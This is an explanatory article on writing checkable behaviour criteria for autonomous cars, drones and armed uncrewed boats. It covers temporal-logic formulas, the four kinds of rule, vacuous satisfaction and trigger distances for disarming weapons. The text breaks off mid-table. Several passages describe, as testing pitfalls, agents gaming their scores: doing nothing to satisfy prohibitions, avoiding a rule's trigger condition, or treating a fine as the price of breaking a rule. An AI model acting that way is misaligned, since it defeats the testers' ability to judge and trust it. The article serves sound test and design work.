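# Behaviour criteria for autonomous agents: required, prohibited and conditional behaviours in traffic and military operations

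## What a behaviour criterion is

A behaviour criterion is a rule about what an autonomous agent must or must not do, worded exactly enough that someone can check whether the agent followed it. An autonomous agent here is a machine that selects and carries out its own actions without a person steering it, such as a driverless car, a drone or an uncrewed boat. "Stop at the stop sign", "keep to the speed limit" and "do not arm weapons near a naval vessel" are behaviour criteria once someone has defined "stop", "arm" and "near". Traffic codes and military orders contain many such rules, but they were written for people, who fill in much of what the wording leaves out.

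A driverless car is carrying a passenger along a route with a stop sign. An observer could ask whether the car reached the address (task success), how quickly and smoothly it got there (effectiveness), or whether it came to a full stop at the sign before crossing the line (a behaviour criterion). The answer to one question does not settle the others. A car that rolls through the sign at 10 km/h will probably still arrive, slightly earlier than if it had stopped, and a car that stops correctly may then break down and fail the task. Because rolling through saves time, a single score for the whole trip could reward breaking the rule.

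Defence testers have long experience with the first two questions. AFIT, the US Air Force Institute of Technology, sorts the usual measures for military systems into measures of performance, effectiveness and suitability, which cover qualities such as speed, range, lethality and reliability. AFIT notes that testers have no historical measures for perceiving, reasoning and deciding.

### Why testers need the third question

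Results are a poor guide to whether an agent chose well. A mission can succeed or fail for many reasons, as Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) point out in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government). A vehicle may pick a sound goal and carry it out badly, or make the best choice it could with the information it had and still fail. Porter and colleagues recommend that testers also record progress during the mission, as a football coach looks at yards gained on each play as well as the final score. That helps in judging single decisions, but a car can make good progress while skipping a stop sign.

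Testers could do without a separate check on conduct when machines were simpler. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), also from the same institute, explains what changed. Its example of a simpler system is anti-lock brakes, which compare a sensor reading with a threshold and either pump the brakes or leave them alone. An engineer can list every action such a system will ever take. The newer systems it describes combine data from several kinds of sensor into an internal model of the world, and use that model to work out possible courses of action instead of picking from a list written by their designers. They then rank the options and select one based on current conditions, other vehicles and people, the commander's intent and the machine's own state. Inspectors therefore cannot review a full list of actions in advance and remove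 the unacceptable ones, because the system generates its options only while it is running.

The situations are as hard to list as the actions. Sparrow and colleagues call this the state-space explosion, where a "state" combines the machine's sensor readings, memory, mission and available courses of action. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists ten weather factors, including humidity and sun angle, along with terrain, background clutter, adversaries and teammates. It puts the possible combinations at "billions to trillions". This is plausible, since thirty factors with two settings each give more than a billion combinations, and forty give more than a trillion.

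Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers cannot rely on a sample of situations to assess an autonomous system. To draw a fair sample, a tester must know how often each kind of situation will come up, and that distribution is likely to be unknown for these systems, even with no enemy trying to create awkward cases. The systems' responses are also highly nonlinear, meaning that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the action. Good behaviour at two test points is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour at a point between them.

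They conclude from this that mission-level results and "black box" testing (watching inputs and outputs only) can never be enough, and they ask for instruments that expose the machine's perception, reasoning and selection separately. A behaviour criterion does not replace those instruments, and a rule such as "stop at the sign" does not reduce the number of situations. But testers can use the rule to judge any recorded trip, including trips that no test designer imagined. Without some such standard, testers using the instruments would have nothing to compare the machine's conduct with. Myers and Saigol (2020), who worked on a British database of driving scenarios for type approval (the official clearance of a vehicle model), found manual review of the results impractical at the scale required. Their framework therefore relies on scoring rules, including prescriptive ones, which are measurable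 rules that the system must always follow. Testers of military systems call a procedure that does this scoring a normative oracle.

Human drivers need much shorter tests than autonomous cars do. Porter and colleagues observe that a sixteen-year-old taking a driving test does not need a full examination of sight, motor control and judgement. A brief eye test and a drive are enough, because humans share those faculties and have already exercised them at school and in ordinary life, and the examiner can assume that the candidate wants to stay alive. Nobody can assume any of this about an autonomous car. Porter and colleagues also remark that when people imagine a machine deciding badly, they often end up describing programmers who failed to specify "common sense" goals that everybody took for granted. Behaviour criteria are one way to write down some of those goals.

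### Obligation, prohibition and permission

The vocabulary for such rules comes from ordinary talk about duties, which logicians study in deontic logic. An obligation is something one must do, such as returning a library book. A prohibition is something one must not do, such as smoking in the library. A permission is something one may do, such as using the reading room.

Logicians write O for obligation, so O(return) means that returning a book is obligatory. Using ¬ for "not", they can define prohibition and permission in terms of obligation. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, as in O(¬smoke), and a permission is the absence of a prohibition, as in ¬O(¬read).

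An agent cannot violate a permission, because using it and ignoring it are equally acceptable. A rule that someone can check for compliance must therefore be an obligation, which an agent can fail to meet, or a prohibition, which it can breach. Permissions matter mainly when they lift a prohibition that would otherwise apply. Obligations and prohibitions can each hold at all times or only under a stated condition, so there are four kinds of behaviour criterion.

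The Department of Defense warns that behaviour that is desirable in one set of circumstances is frequently undesirable in another. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. A complete requirement therefore has to state both the actions available and the circumstances in which each is correct.

### Rules about time

Most rules for agents also involve time. To check them, a tester needs a trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's states and actions. A car's trace might give its speed and position ten times a second from departure to arrival. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about traces.

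Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, recount that early work on proving programs correct used preconditions and postconditions, which state what holds before a program starts and after it ends. This approach suits a program that computes an answer and halts, but it neglects software that runs indefinitely and reacts to events. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for such systems. A postcondition can state that the car is at the address, but a description of the start and end of the trip leaves out whether the car stopped at the sign on the way.

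Four operators are enough for most of the rules that follow.

| Operator | Symbol | What it means | Everyday sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | □ | the statement holds now and at every later moment | "The smoke alarm always has a battery in it." |
| eventually | ◇ | the statement holds now or at some later moment | "The post will come sooner or later." |
| within t seconds | ◇≤t | the statement holds at some moment in the next t seconds | "The lift will be here within 30 seconds." |
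| previously | ◆ | the statement held at some earlier moment | "She has already locked the front door." |

Engineering papers often write G for □ and F for ◇. The meaning is the same.

A single recorded moment without a battery is enough to show that "always" was false, but no finite recording can show that "eventually" without a deadline was false, because the post might still come tomorrow. A rule such as "the car must eventually pull over for the ambulance" is therefore nearly useless to a tester. Adding "within 10 seconds" lets the tester see whether the car broke the rule.

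The operators can be combined. Let *cross* mean that the car is crossing the stop line and *stopped* that it is standing still at that line, and read the arrow → as "if ... then". A simple version of the stop-sign rule could be written as □(*cross* → ◆*stopped*), which means that at every moment, if the car is crossing the line, then it stood still there at some earlier moment. This version is too weak, because a car that stopped at the sign on Monday satisfies it when driving straight through on Tuesday, if the trace covers both days. The formula □(*cross* → ◆≤10 *stopped*) fixes this by requiring a stop within the last ten seconds. A car that waits a full minute for cross-traffic still satisfies it, because the car was standing still until just before it crossed.

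These formulas only describe traces. An obligation makes a formula a rule for the agent by requiring the agent's traces to fit it.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, draws a similar division between "always" and "eventually" in an agent's goals. Invariant goals, such as never colliding, are ones an agent must maintain continuously and never finishes. Transient goals, such as completing a parking manoeuvre, are ones it reaches and can then set aside. Sifakis insists that an agent has to pursue both kinds together. A car that never left the garage would avoid collisions, but it would not complete any of its transient goals that require driving.

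### Norms, physical limits and preferences

Sifakis distinguishes physical constraints from norms, using the examples of concrete barriers across a road and a red light. A physical constraint cannot be broken. The barriers stop the car whatever its software selects, and if an agent's internal model shows the car on the far side, the model is wrong. A norm determines which of the actions possible in a given situation the agent may, must or must not take. The agent can break a norm, and may face a sanction for doing so.

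Sifakis's third category is the value system, by which an agent weighs costs, benefits and risks and prefers one outcome to another. Choosing between a train and a plane, for example, means weighing time against money. Vehicle designers face a similar choice when they decide how readily a car should brake for small objects, since braking for every plastic bag gives a rough ride but ignoring small objects may mean missing something that matters. Sparrow and colleagues cite press reports that Uber had favoured comfort in this trade-off before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. They wrote before investigators had finished their work and offer the case only as an illustration.

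Behaviour criteria are norms, which means that an agent can violate them and a tester can identify the violation. "The car must not drive through the barrier" does not qualify if the car is physically unable to do so, because there is nothing to test. "The ride should be comfortable" becomes a norm only when somebody sets a threshold, such as a maximum deceleration in ordinary traffic. Until then, a tester can take measurements but cannot report a breach.

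Norms and preferences are less clearly separated inside the agent than this suggests. Sifakis allows that breaking a norm may improve performance as well as bring a sanction, calls this a classic trade-off, and lists legality with safety, comfort and efficiency among the values a driverless car might weigh. An agent designed this way could come to treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. The tester still checks whether the car stopped, and counts anything it gained by driving on under effectiveness.

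A verdict on whether an agent met a behaviour criterion leaves out the agent's reasons. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit in its records with one that speeds because it has calculated that this is the only way to avoid a crash. Both traces show a car breaking the speed limit, but the remedies differ. In the first case an engineer corrects the data, and in the second somebody with authority over the rule has to decide whether it needs an exception. Fisher and colleagues say that regulators sometimes need to know why an agent acted as it did.

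### Who writes the criteria

Legislators and regulators write the traffic rules. The driver of an ordinary car is responsible for following them, but Fisher and colleagues note that an owner who lets the car drive itself must hand over that duty as well as the steering. Expert panels at standards bodies publish guidance on how to demonstrate compliance. Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that most of these standards barely covered autonomy, and that it was not yet possible to turn a written standard into a formal specification that software could check. In military operations, commanders do the equivalent work by issuing rules of engagement, which are orders that specify when, where and against whom force may be used.

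Developers then have to turn all this into something they can build. *Defining required behaviour*, a guidance page from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, puts the task at the start of a safety argument. Developers first specify how the robot must behave to be sufficiently safe, and only then try to demonstrate that it does. In the car industry, best-practice guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) has developers break the driving task down into behavioural competencies and attach test criteria to them.

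Testers come last in this sequence, but the Department of Defense's guidebook calls it essential to involve people experienced in testing autonomous behaviour while others are still drafting the requirements. As an example of what happens without them, it describes a team of systems engineers who want a robot arm to pick up a tool without hitting anything. They write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", but no arm can satisfy both because the tool is an object. They might instead forbid contact with the objects on a list, but that would allow the arm to hit anything not listed. Or they might keep only the most general statement and delete the rest because they consider it untestable, in which case the designer learns nothing about what the arm should do.

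The guidebook advises such a team to state what the system should do and let the designer decide how, unless the way it is done is itself a requirement. This is sound for most of a car's journey, since it matters little which lane the car used, but at the stop sign the law prescribes how the car must behave.

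## The four kinds of rule

A behaviour criterion either requires or prohibits a behaviour, with or without a condition, which gives four kinds of rule. The agent must perform required behaviour on every occasion the rule covers, and must never perform prohibited behaviour. It must perform conditionally required behaviour while, or once, a stated condition holds, and must not perform conditionally prohibited behaviour while a stated condition holds.

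In the formulas below, *p* is a statement about the agent, such as "the car is at or below the speed limit", and *c* is the condition. The distances and times are only examples.

| Kind | Formula | Traffic example | Military example | What counts as a violation | When it becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | □*p* | Keep to the speed limit | Keep transmitting your position to the operator | *p* is false at some moment | At that moment |
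| Prohibited | □¬*p* | Never hit a pedestrian | Never release poison gas | *p* is true at some moment | At that moment |
| Conditionally required | □(*c* → ◇≤t *p*) | Once an ambulance approaches with its siren on, be at the roadside within 10 seconds | Once the vehicle can no longer move, have its weapons disarmed within 5 seconds | *c* holds, and *p* is false then and for the next t seconds | When the t seconds run out |
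| Conditionally prohibited | □(*c* → ¬*p*) | Do not enter the junction while the light is red | Do not arm weapons within 2 km of a naval vessel | *c* and *p* are true at the same moment | At that moment |

In three of the rows, a single moment of the trace is enough to show a violation, but the conditional requirement needs a stretch of trace. If the siren starts at noon, a car still in its lane seven seconds later has not yet broken the rule. The trace shows a violation only at ten seconds past noon, even if it was clear earlier that the car was boxed in and would not move in time. Setting t to zero turns the formula into □(*c* → *p*), which suits rules such as "keep the headlights on while it is dark".

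The choice of *p* needs care, because the formula for a conditional requirement starts a new clock at every moment when *c* holds. Suppose the siren lasts twenty seconds and the car pulls over at second 8 and stays put. If *p* means "the car is standing at the roadside", *p* is true at some point while each clock is running. If *p* means "the car pulls over", *p* is true only at second 8, so the clock that starts at second 9 runs out at second 19 without *p* being true. A tester using that version would record a violation even though the car behaved correctly.

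Prohibitions can also apply to either acts or states. A boat could arm its weapons 50 km from a naval vessel and then sail past the ship with them live. This would break a rule against being armed near the ship, but not a rule against arming near it. The commander presumably wants the stricter rule, but an armed boat could then be in violation without having done anything, if the ship approaches it. It would therefore help to add a conditional requirement to disarm while the ship is still some way off.

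### Occasions and conditions

"Always stop at stop signs" is a conditional requirement, despite the word "always", because the car has to stop only where there is a sign. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on translating British road rules into a form that both people and software can use, quotes a version that requires the driver to stop at a junction with both a stop sign and a solid white line across the road. "Never arm weapons near a naval vessel" is a conditional prohibition, despite the word "never", because it applies only near a naval vessel.

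A rule's formula does not determine which kind of rule it is. The conditional rule □(*c* → *q*) becomes the unconditional rule □*p* if *p* stands for the whole of "*c* → *q*". Likewise, any unconditional rule □*p* is equivalent to the conditional rule □(*true* → *p*), whose condition always holds. The arrow in the previous section's stop-sign formula therefore does not show which kind of rule the formula expresses.

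A more useful approach separates the occasion for an action from the context. The occasion is the point in the agent's activity when the question of doing the action comes up. The context is some further fact that changes the answer. At both a stop sign and a give-way sign, the occasion is the car's arrival at the line. At the stop sign the car must always stop, even if the other road is empty, so stopping is required. At the give-way sign it must stop only if traffic is coming, so stopping is conditionally required.

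The naval rule applies to arming the weapons. The boat is allowed to arm them elsewhere, and someone may have sent it out to do so, but it must not arm them within 2 km of a naval vessel. The rule is therefore a conditional prohibition. The word "never" means only that the rule holds on every day of the mission.

Separating occasion from context helps a tester choose test cases. At a stop sign the correct behaviour is the same on every arrival, so the tester varies the light, the weather and the traffic to see whether the car wrongly changes its behaviour. At a give-way sign the car has to detect whether there is traffic, so the tester needs arrivals with and without it. Two other readings of the taxonomy make it much less useful. If every occasion counts as a condition, nearly the whole traffic code becomes conditional, and little remains in the other rows beyond "never hit a pedestrian".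 If *p* may include every condition, all rules become required behaviour.

Some rules remain hard to classify. The approach of an ambulance could be treated as an occasion on which the car must always pull over, and the formula would look the same. The rule fits better among the conditional requirements because an ambulance can interrupt the car anywhere, whatever it is doing, and a tester cannot use the route map to find the trials.

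Other rules combine two rules in one sentence. Tate and colleagues set out sample requirements for a driverless tractor-trailer, one of which is that it must decide to continue from a stop sign "iff way is clear", where "iff" means "if and only if". The truck must go if the way is clear, which is a conditional requirement, and must not go otherwise, which is a conditional prohibition. If a tester records only that the rule was broken, the record does not show whether the truck stayed when the way was clear or went when it was not.

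Under the next line, the truck continues from the sign "iff earlier stopped traffic has continued". Read literally, the two lines conflict when the road is clear but a car that arrived first is still waiting, because one requires the truck to go and the other prohibits it. Presumably the drafters meant that the truck should go only when both conditions hold. Listing requirements and prohibitions separately makes the mistake easy to see.

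*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), a proposal for software switches on autonomous weapons, requires a weapon to keep tracking a target that has surrendered and prohibits it from attacking that target. Surrender triggers both rules, but a weapon that loses track of the target has broken only the requirement. The proposal also requires a weapon to disarm if it can no longer move, much like the rule in the table.

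### Are requirements and prohibitions mirror images?

Requiring *p* is the same as prohibiting not-*p*. Logicians write this as O(*p*) = F(¬*p*), where F means "forbidden", and it holds for all the formulas above. For example, "keep to the speed limit" and "do not exceed the speed limit" allow exactly the same traces. Similarly, a conditional requirement prohibits *c* from being followed by t seconds without *p*. A single kind of rule would therefore be enough for purely logical purposes.

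An agent can obey prohibitions on actions by doing nothing, so if testers score only those prohibitions, the machine that does least gets the best possible result. A car locked in a garage with its power off hits no pedestrians and enters no junctions on red. A moored boat with dead batteries arms no weapons near anyone, though it also fails to transmit its position. Tate and colleagues raise a milder form of this problem when they ask whether a driverless car hesitates too long before pulling out from a stop sign or a green light. They consider such questions about "good driving" legitimate, but much harder to turn into a scoring procedure than traffic laws.

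The verb in a rule does not reliably show whether an idle agent can break it. The car in the garage keeps to the speed limit, although the table lists that as required behaviour. It also keeps the stop-sign rule, which in effect forbids crossing the line without having stopped. An idle agent breaks a rule only when the rule requires something at a time that comes whether or not the agent acts. For example, an idle agent breaks a rule that requires a position report at every moment, and a car stalled in its lane breaks a rule that requires it to be at the roadside once a siren is approaching.

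A drafter can therefore check whether a machine that did nothing would comply with each rule. If it would comply with all of them, the list only restrains the agent, and any incentive to be useful has to come from the task score. Such a list is acceptable as long as the people reading the results know this.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. A car travelling at 100 km/h will soon hit something if its software stops sending commands, and a drone that switches off its motors falls. A moving machine has to carry out a manoeuvre to become safely idle, and the rules have to require that manoeuvre.

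Required and prohibited behaviours also need different kinds of evidence. Fasano and Silva (2026), in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, distinguish positive requirements, which state what a system shall do, from negative ones, which state what it "shall not do under any conditions". Testers can often check a positive requirement with a demonstration or a measurement against a threshold. For a negative requirement, they need evidence from a wide range of conditions that the behaviour does not occur. Fasano and Silva therefore call for many scenarios, stress tests and fault injection (deliberately breaking something, such as a sensor, to see how the system reacts).

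This is right for the positive requirements they have in mind, which are mostly capabilities such as navigation precision or the probability of detecting an object. One successful dive to 200 metres shows that a vehicle can reach 200 metres. But "the car always stops at stop signs" is the same rule as "the car never runs a stop sign", so it covers just as many situations. Testers who demonstrate the required behaviour once learn that the car can stop, but they learn very little about how reliably it does. Even a hundred correct stops do not prove that the car will stop at the next sign.

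### Safety, liveness and deadlines

Computer scientists divide statements about behaviour differently. Tate and colleagues summarise a result from the theory of computing that any claim about how a system behaves breaks down into safety claims, about what will not happen, and liveness claims, about what must eventually happen. "Safety" here is a technical term with no necessary connection to harm, so "the car never plays jazz" is a safety property.

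Under the usual definitions, a property is a safety property if every trace that violates it contains a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. "Never hit a pedestrian" is a safety property, because once the car has hit a pedestrian, nothing it does later can make the property true of that trip. A property is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. "The car eventually pulls over" is a liveness property, because a finite recording can't show that the car will never pull over.

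The instruction to the truck at the stop sign, "Wait until the way is clear, then go", combines a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is that the truck does not go before the way is clear, and the liveness property is that it eventually goes once the way is clear. A truck that waits for ever satisfies the safety property, but it violates the liveness property if the way clears.

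Obligations can be liveness or safety properties. "Eventually pull over" is a liveness property, but an obligation with a deadline is a safety property, as is the prohibition "never hit a pedestrian". If a trace violates □(*c* → ◇≤10 *p*), then at some moment *c* held, and *p* was false then and throughout the following ten seconds. Nothing that happens after those ten seconds can undo the violation, so the rule is a safety property.

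All four formulas in the table, including both kinds of requirement, are therefore safety properties. This helps testers because any violation will show up in a recording of finite length. Requirements still behave differently from prohibitions when an agent is idle.

| Rule | Does a car stalled in its lane break it? | Type of property |
|---|---|---|
| Never drive into a pedestrian | No | Safety |
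| Be at the roadside within 10 seconds of the siren | Yes, after 10 seconds | Safety |
| Be at the roadside eventually after the siren | Only if it stays there for ever, which no recording can show | Liveness |

A car that reaches the roadside after 10.1 seconds misses the deadline and violates the rule, even if the ambulance passed without slowing. Without a deadline, this car would not be in violation, but neither would a car that never moved. Most drafters should accept the occasional harsh result, since they can lengthen a deadline that proves too short.

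Deadlines also leave some results undecided. If the recording stops four seconds after the siren starts, with the car still in its lane, the car has neither kept nor broken the rule. Testers need either a third result for such cases or a recording that continues for at least t seconds after the condition last held.

### Rules kept because nothing happened

In logic, "if *c* then *q*" is false only when *c* is true and *q* is false. A conditional rule whose condition never arises therefore counts as kept, which is called vacuous satisfaction. For example, a boat that makes 200 test runs in an empty bay never breaks a rule against arming weapons near a naval vessel, but the testers learn nothing about whether it would follow that rule if a naval vessel were nearby.

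For a conditional rule, the tester should count how often the condition arose as well as how often the agent did the right thing. Twelve correct responses out of twelve are evidence that the agent follows the rule, but an absence of violations is not evidence if the condition never arose. The tester should count episodes rather than recorded moments, because an ambulance that is audible for twenty seconds produces two hundred entries in a trace sampled ten times a second but tests the car only once.

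The count is also useful for the other kinds of rule. "Never hit a pedestrian" has no condition, so it can't be satisfied vacuously in the logician's sense. But a week of driving on a track with no people on it gives almost no evidence about whether the car would hit one. For a rule like this, the occasions on which the car could break it play the same part as the condition in a conditional rule, and a result of "no violations" means little unless the reader knows how many there were.

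An agent can also act so that a rule's condition never arises, which leaves no cases in the record to judge it by. A car that plans its route around every stop sign is probably harmless. The problem is worse when drafters define the condition by what the agent perceives. If *c* means "the car's microphones have picked up a siren", a car with a broken microphone never breaks the ambulance rule. If *c* means "an ambulance with its siren on is within 100 metres", the same car breaks the rule. The second wording is better for judging the car, but the tester then needs a record of the ambulance's position from a source other than the car.

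Another of Tate and colleagues' requirements for the driverless truck shows how vacuous satisfaction can hide a gap. The truck must decide to pull over if it has a flat tyre and there is a suitable place to do so. On a long bridge with no hard shoulder, the condition is false, so the truck satisfies this rule whatever it does. A separate line in the specification allows the truck to operate only if it has no flat tyres, defined as 50 to 60 psi in every tyre. A truck with one tyre at 40 psi in the middle of the bridge may not keep operating, but has no instruction about what to do instead.

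### What no rule mentions

If permission is the absence of a prohibition, the truck on the bridge may do anything the rules do not prohibit, such as stopping in its lane, putting on its hazard lights or sounding its horn. Traffic law generally works this way. For example, drivers may change the radio station without a rule that allows it.

This default is much more dangerous for a weapon, since a drafter who forgets to prohibit something has allowed it. The opposite default takes only one extra rule, a conditional prohibition with a very wide condition: □(¬*authorised* → ¬*attack*). Under this rule the weapon may not attack anything unless somebody has authorised the attack, so if the drafter overlooks a case, the weapon does not act. It may then fail to fire when the commander wanted it to, but that is usually the less harmful mistake.

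*Humanitarian Algorithms* proposes a design that takes a middle course. The weapon carries out attacks that the rules allow, as programmed, and the software blocks those that the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid. If an attack is merely "not forbidden", the software gives a human operator the option to carry it out. This is sensible in principle because a person considers the cases that the rules don't address, but it depends on being able to reach that person. Fasano and Silva write about uncrewed submarines, which have no satellite link at depth and only a slow, intermittent acoustic one. Such a vehicle needs a default for when nobody answers, and for the use of weapons that default should be not to attack.

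The four kinds of rule can express either default, so whoever writes a rule set has to state which one applies. Otherwise, when the agent does something unforeseen, a tester cannot tell whether it has broken a rule or done something that nobody thought to forbid.

### Other ways of sorting rules

Sifakis sorts actions into permitted, required and prohibited. The four-way scheme leaves out permissions because an agent cannot violate them. However, a car that sits through a green light breaks no rule unless somebody has also written a requirement to move off, so a tester working only from a list of possible violations might miss this behaviour. A list of permitted actions would help to identify an agent that treats permissions as prohibitions.

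AFIT sorts measures for military systems into performance, effectiveness and suitability, according to what a commander can learn from them. Tate and colleagues apply this division to their truck and place the traffic rules under performance, where the measures are constraints that the truck passes or fails. The metric for "Stops at red lights" is the distance from the light or its stripe at which the truck stops. "Follows local traffic laws" is also listed there, but without a metric. It covers the whole traffic code, so a tester cannot use it until someone has divided the code into separate rules. The flat-tyre restriction appears under suitability, although it is a conditional prohibition. AFIT's division and the four kinds of rule serve different purposes, and a programme can use both.

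Rules can also be classified by legal force. *Mind the Gaps* explains that British road rules with a highlighted MUST or MUST NOT rest directly on statute, and that a driver who breaks one is guilty of an offence. The words distinguish requirements from prohibitions, and the capitals show how serious the rule is in law. These distinctions are independent, so breaking a conditional prohibition may or may not be an offence.

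A two-way division appears in older work on software assistants. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studied agents that vary how much they decide for themselves and hand other decisions to people. As a test case, a research group at the University of Southern California used a set of assistants for more than six months to reschedule meetings, order meals and find speakers. Each assistant weighed the expected disruption of interrupting its user against the harm of a wrong or late decision.

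The assistants made many thousands of these choices, and Scerri and colleagues judged them consistently sensible. Users still sometimes wanted to be certain that a decision would come to them in particular circumstances, which amounts to a conditional requirement that the agent hand over control. The researchers therefore added "safety constraints", which let a user prohibit an agent from taking a particular action or require it to take one. One research group's experience is thin evidence, but it suggests that people may want firm rules even when they have little reason to complain about an agent's judgement. These constraints differ from what computer scientists call "safety properties", because a safety constraint can require the agent to do something eventually and a safety property cannot.

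Fasano and Silva's positive and negative requirements are close to required and prohibited behaviour, and dividing each by whether it has a condition gives the four kinds. Their examples show why this division is useful. They define a negative requirement as something the system shall not do under any conditions. Their first example, forbidden types of target, fits this definition. But they also list manoeuvres near sensitive infrastructure and entry into certain regions without authorisation. These are conditional prohibitions, since the manoeuvres are acceptable in open water and entry is acceptable with permission.

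The list ends with conditions that trigger an abort and a safe recovery. An abort is something the vehicle must do, so this is a conditional requirement, even though it is listed under "shall not". The mistake could matter in the proposed design, where separate software enforces all the negative requirements, mainly by blocking forbidden actions. Blocking an action is enough to keep a vehicle out of a restricted area, but to recover a vehicle safely when its sensors are failing, something has to start a new action.

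Calling all these rules unconditional also makes it easy to leave their conditions undefined. For example, "No prohibited manoeuvres near sensitive infrastructure" leaves undefined what distance counts as near. A drafter who has to write the rule as □(*c* → ¬*p*) can easily see that *c* still needs a definition.

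## How the condition in a conditional rule is written

The rule "Do not arm weapons near a naval vessel" leaves much of its condition undefined. A checkable version might read: "In the exercise area, once the measured distance to a naval vessel falls to 2,250 m, the boat must disarm its weapons within 5 seconds and keep them disarmed until the distance rises above 2,600 m." These figures, and all later figures for the boat, are illustrative.

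### The parts of a condition

The longer version states where the rule applies, what triggers it, how long the boat has to act and what ends the duty. If the drafter omits any of these, a tester will meet cases where nobody can judge whether the boat complied.

| Part | Wording in the arming rule | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | "In the exercise area" | Testers may disagree about a boat moored in a naval port with warships all around it |
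| What switches it on | "once the measured distance to a naval vessel falls to 2,250 m" | The 5 seconds have no starting point |
| Deadline | "within 5 seconds" | An armed boat could always disarm later, so no recording can show a violation |
| What ends it | "until the distance rises above 2,600 m" | Nobody knows whether a boat that re-arms the next day has broken the rule |

In FRET, a requirements tool from NASA, engineers write each rule in restricted English, with separate fields for scope, condition and timing. A NASA tutorial gives the example of an autopilot that must maintain altitude whenever the pilot has selected "altitude hold". The example has no stated scope, so FRET uses the default scope, which is that the rule always applies. With such a default, an incomplete rule can still be checked, but it may cover more than its drafter intended.

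One version of the rule in the tutorial says the autopilot must "always" maintain altitude if altitude hold is selected. The duty starts when altitude hold is selected and has no end condition, so, read literally, the rule requires the autopilot to hold its altitude for the rest of the flight, even after the pilot switches altitude hold off. A second NASA presentation puts the condition inside the duty, so in cruising mode the autopilot must always satisfy "if altitude hold, then maintain altitude". Under this version, the autopilot has to maintain altitude only while altitude hold is on.

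Drafters also have to choose between a condition that triggers a duty once and one that sets a new deadline at every moment it holds, as *c* does in □(*c* → ◇≤t *p*). Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, write collision rules for ships as formulas that avoid repeated deadlines. A ship's duty to give way begins only if an encounter is absent at one time step and then present throughout a set reaction time. Each encounter therefore sets at most one deadline, and encounters shorter than the reaction time set none.

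They also set two deadlines, one for the ship to manoeuvre and a later one to be off the collision course. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adapts these formulas, but starts the window for the manoeuvre only after the encounter has persisted for the set time. A drafter who copies this version has to decide whether a turn made before then should count.

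Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, allows a rule to have one more part, a countermeasure for when the agent breaks it. For example, the boat could turn away and alert the operator if the weapons are still armed after 5 seconds.

### Where the arming rule switches on

The commander's aim is that no weapon is armed within 2,000 m of a naval vessel. A boat that waits for a reading of 2,000 m before it starts to disarm will fail, because the reading may be wrong and disarming takes time. Suppose that the measured distance can be wrong by up to 150 m, the two vessels are closing at 20 m/s, and disarming takes 5 seconds. The boat then has to start at

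2,000 + 150 + (20 × 5) = 2,250 m.

In the worst case, the reading is 2,250 m and the true distance is 2,100 m. Five seconds later the vessels are 100 m closer, and the weapons become safe just as the true distance reaches 2,000 m.

This works only if the inputs are worst-case figures. If 150 m were one standard deviation of a normally distributed error, the ship would be closer than the boat had allowed for in about 16% of readings. The closing speed depends on both vessels. If the ship turns towards the boat and the closing speed rises to 30 m/s, the weapons could still be armed at 1,950 m.

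The calculation also assumes that the boat checks the distance continuously. Checking once a second can add as much as 20 m. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for an uncrewed boat that decides which rule applies only once every 60 seconds. At 20 m/s, that interval would add as much as 1,200 m. The delay is acceptable in their system because a separate short-range layer runs every 5 seconds and can avoid a collision without waiting for that decision.

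### Where it switches off

Suppose a naval vessel keeps pace with the boat at a true distance of 2,250 m, but the readings vary between 2,100 and 2,400 m. If the same distance switched the rule on and off, the boat might disarm and re-arm every few seconds. Each switch would also start a new 5-second clock, and a tester could count dozens of episodes in a single encounter.

A second, larger distance for switching off prevents this. When the reading first falls to 2,250 m, the true distance could be as much as 2,400 m. If the ship stays there, a later reading could be as high as 2,550 m. The switch-off distance therefore has to be above 2,550 m, and 2,600 m leaves a small margin. Engineers call the gap between the switch-on and switch-off distances hysteresis. Thermostats use the same method to keep the heating from turning on and off repeatedly.

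Eriksen and colleagues use a much wider gap. Their system starts to apply a collision rule when it predicts that another vessel will pass within 900 m, and drops the rule because of distance only when the predicted passing distance reaches 2,000 m. It enters its emergency state when the other vessel is less than 20 seconds from a critical distance, and one way it can leave that state is if this time rises to 25 seconds.

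Because of the gap, a single moment of the trace is no longer enough to judge the boat. At a reading of 2,400 m, an approaching boat may be armed, but a boat that has just been closer may not. A formula for the rule needs another operator, "until". Let *on* mean that the reading is at or below 2,250 m and *off* that it is above 2,600 m:

□(*on* → ◇≤5 (¬*armed* until *off*)).

In many temporal logics, "A until B" is false if B never happens. A boat that stayed disarmed beside a ship to the end of the recording would therefore fail a rule written this way. The drafter should use "weak until", which also allows A to continue forever.

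### What is true and what the agent believes

The boat acts on what its software has recorded, which may be wrong. Saying that it "believes" a ship is near means only that the software has recorded one as near. The commander's rule is about where ships are, but the boat can follow only a rule about what it believes. The table compares the two rules for a boat with its weapons armed.

| Is a naval vessel within 2,000 m? | Does the boat believe so? | Rule about the world | Rule about belief | What needs repair |
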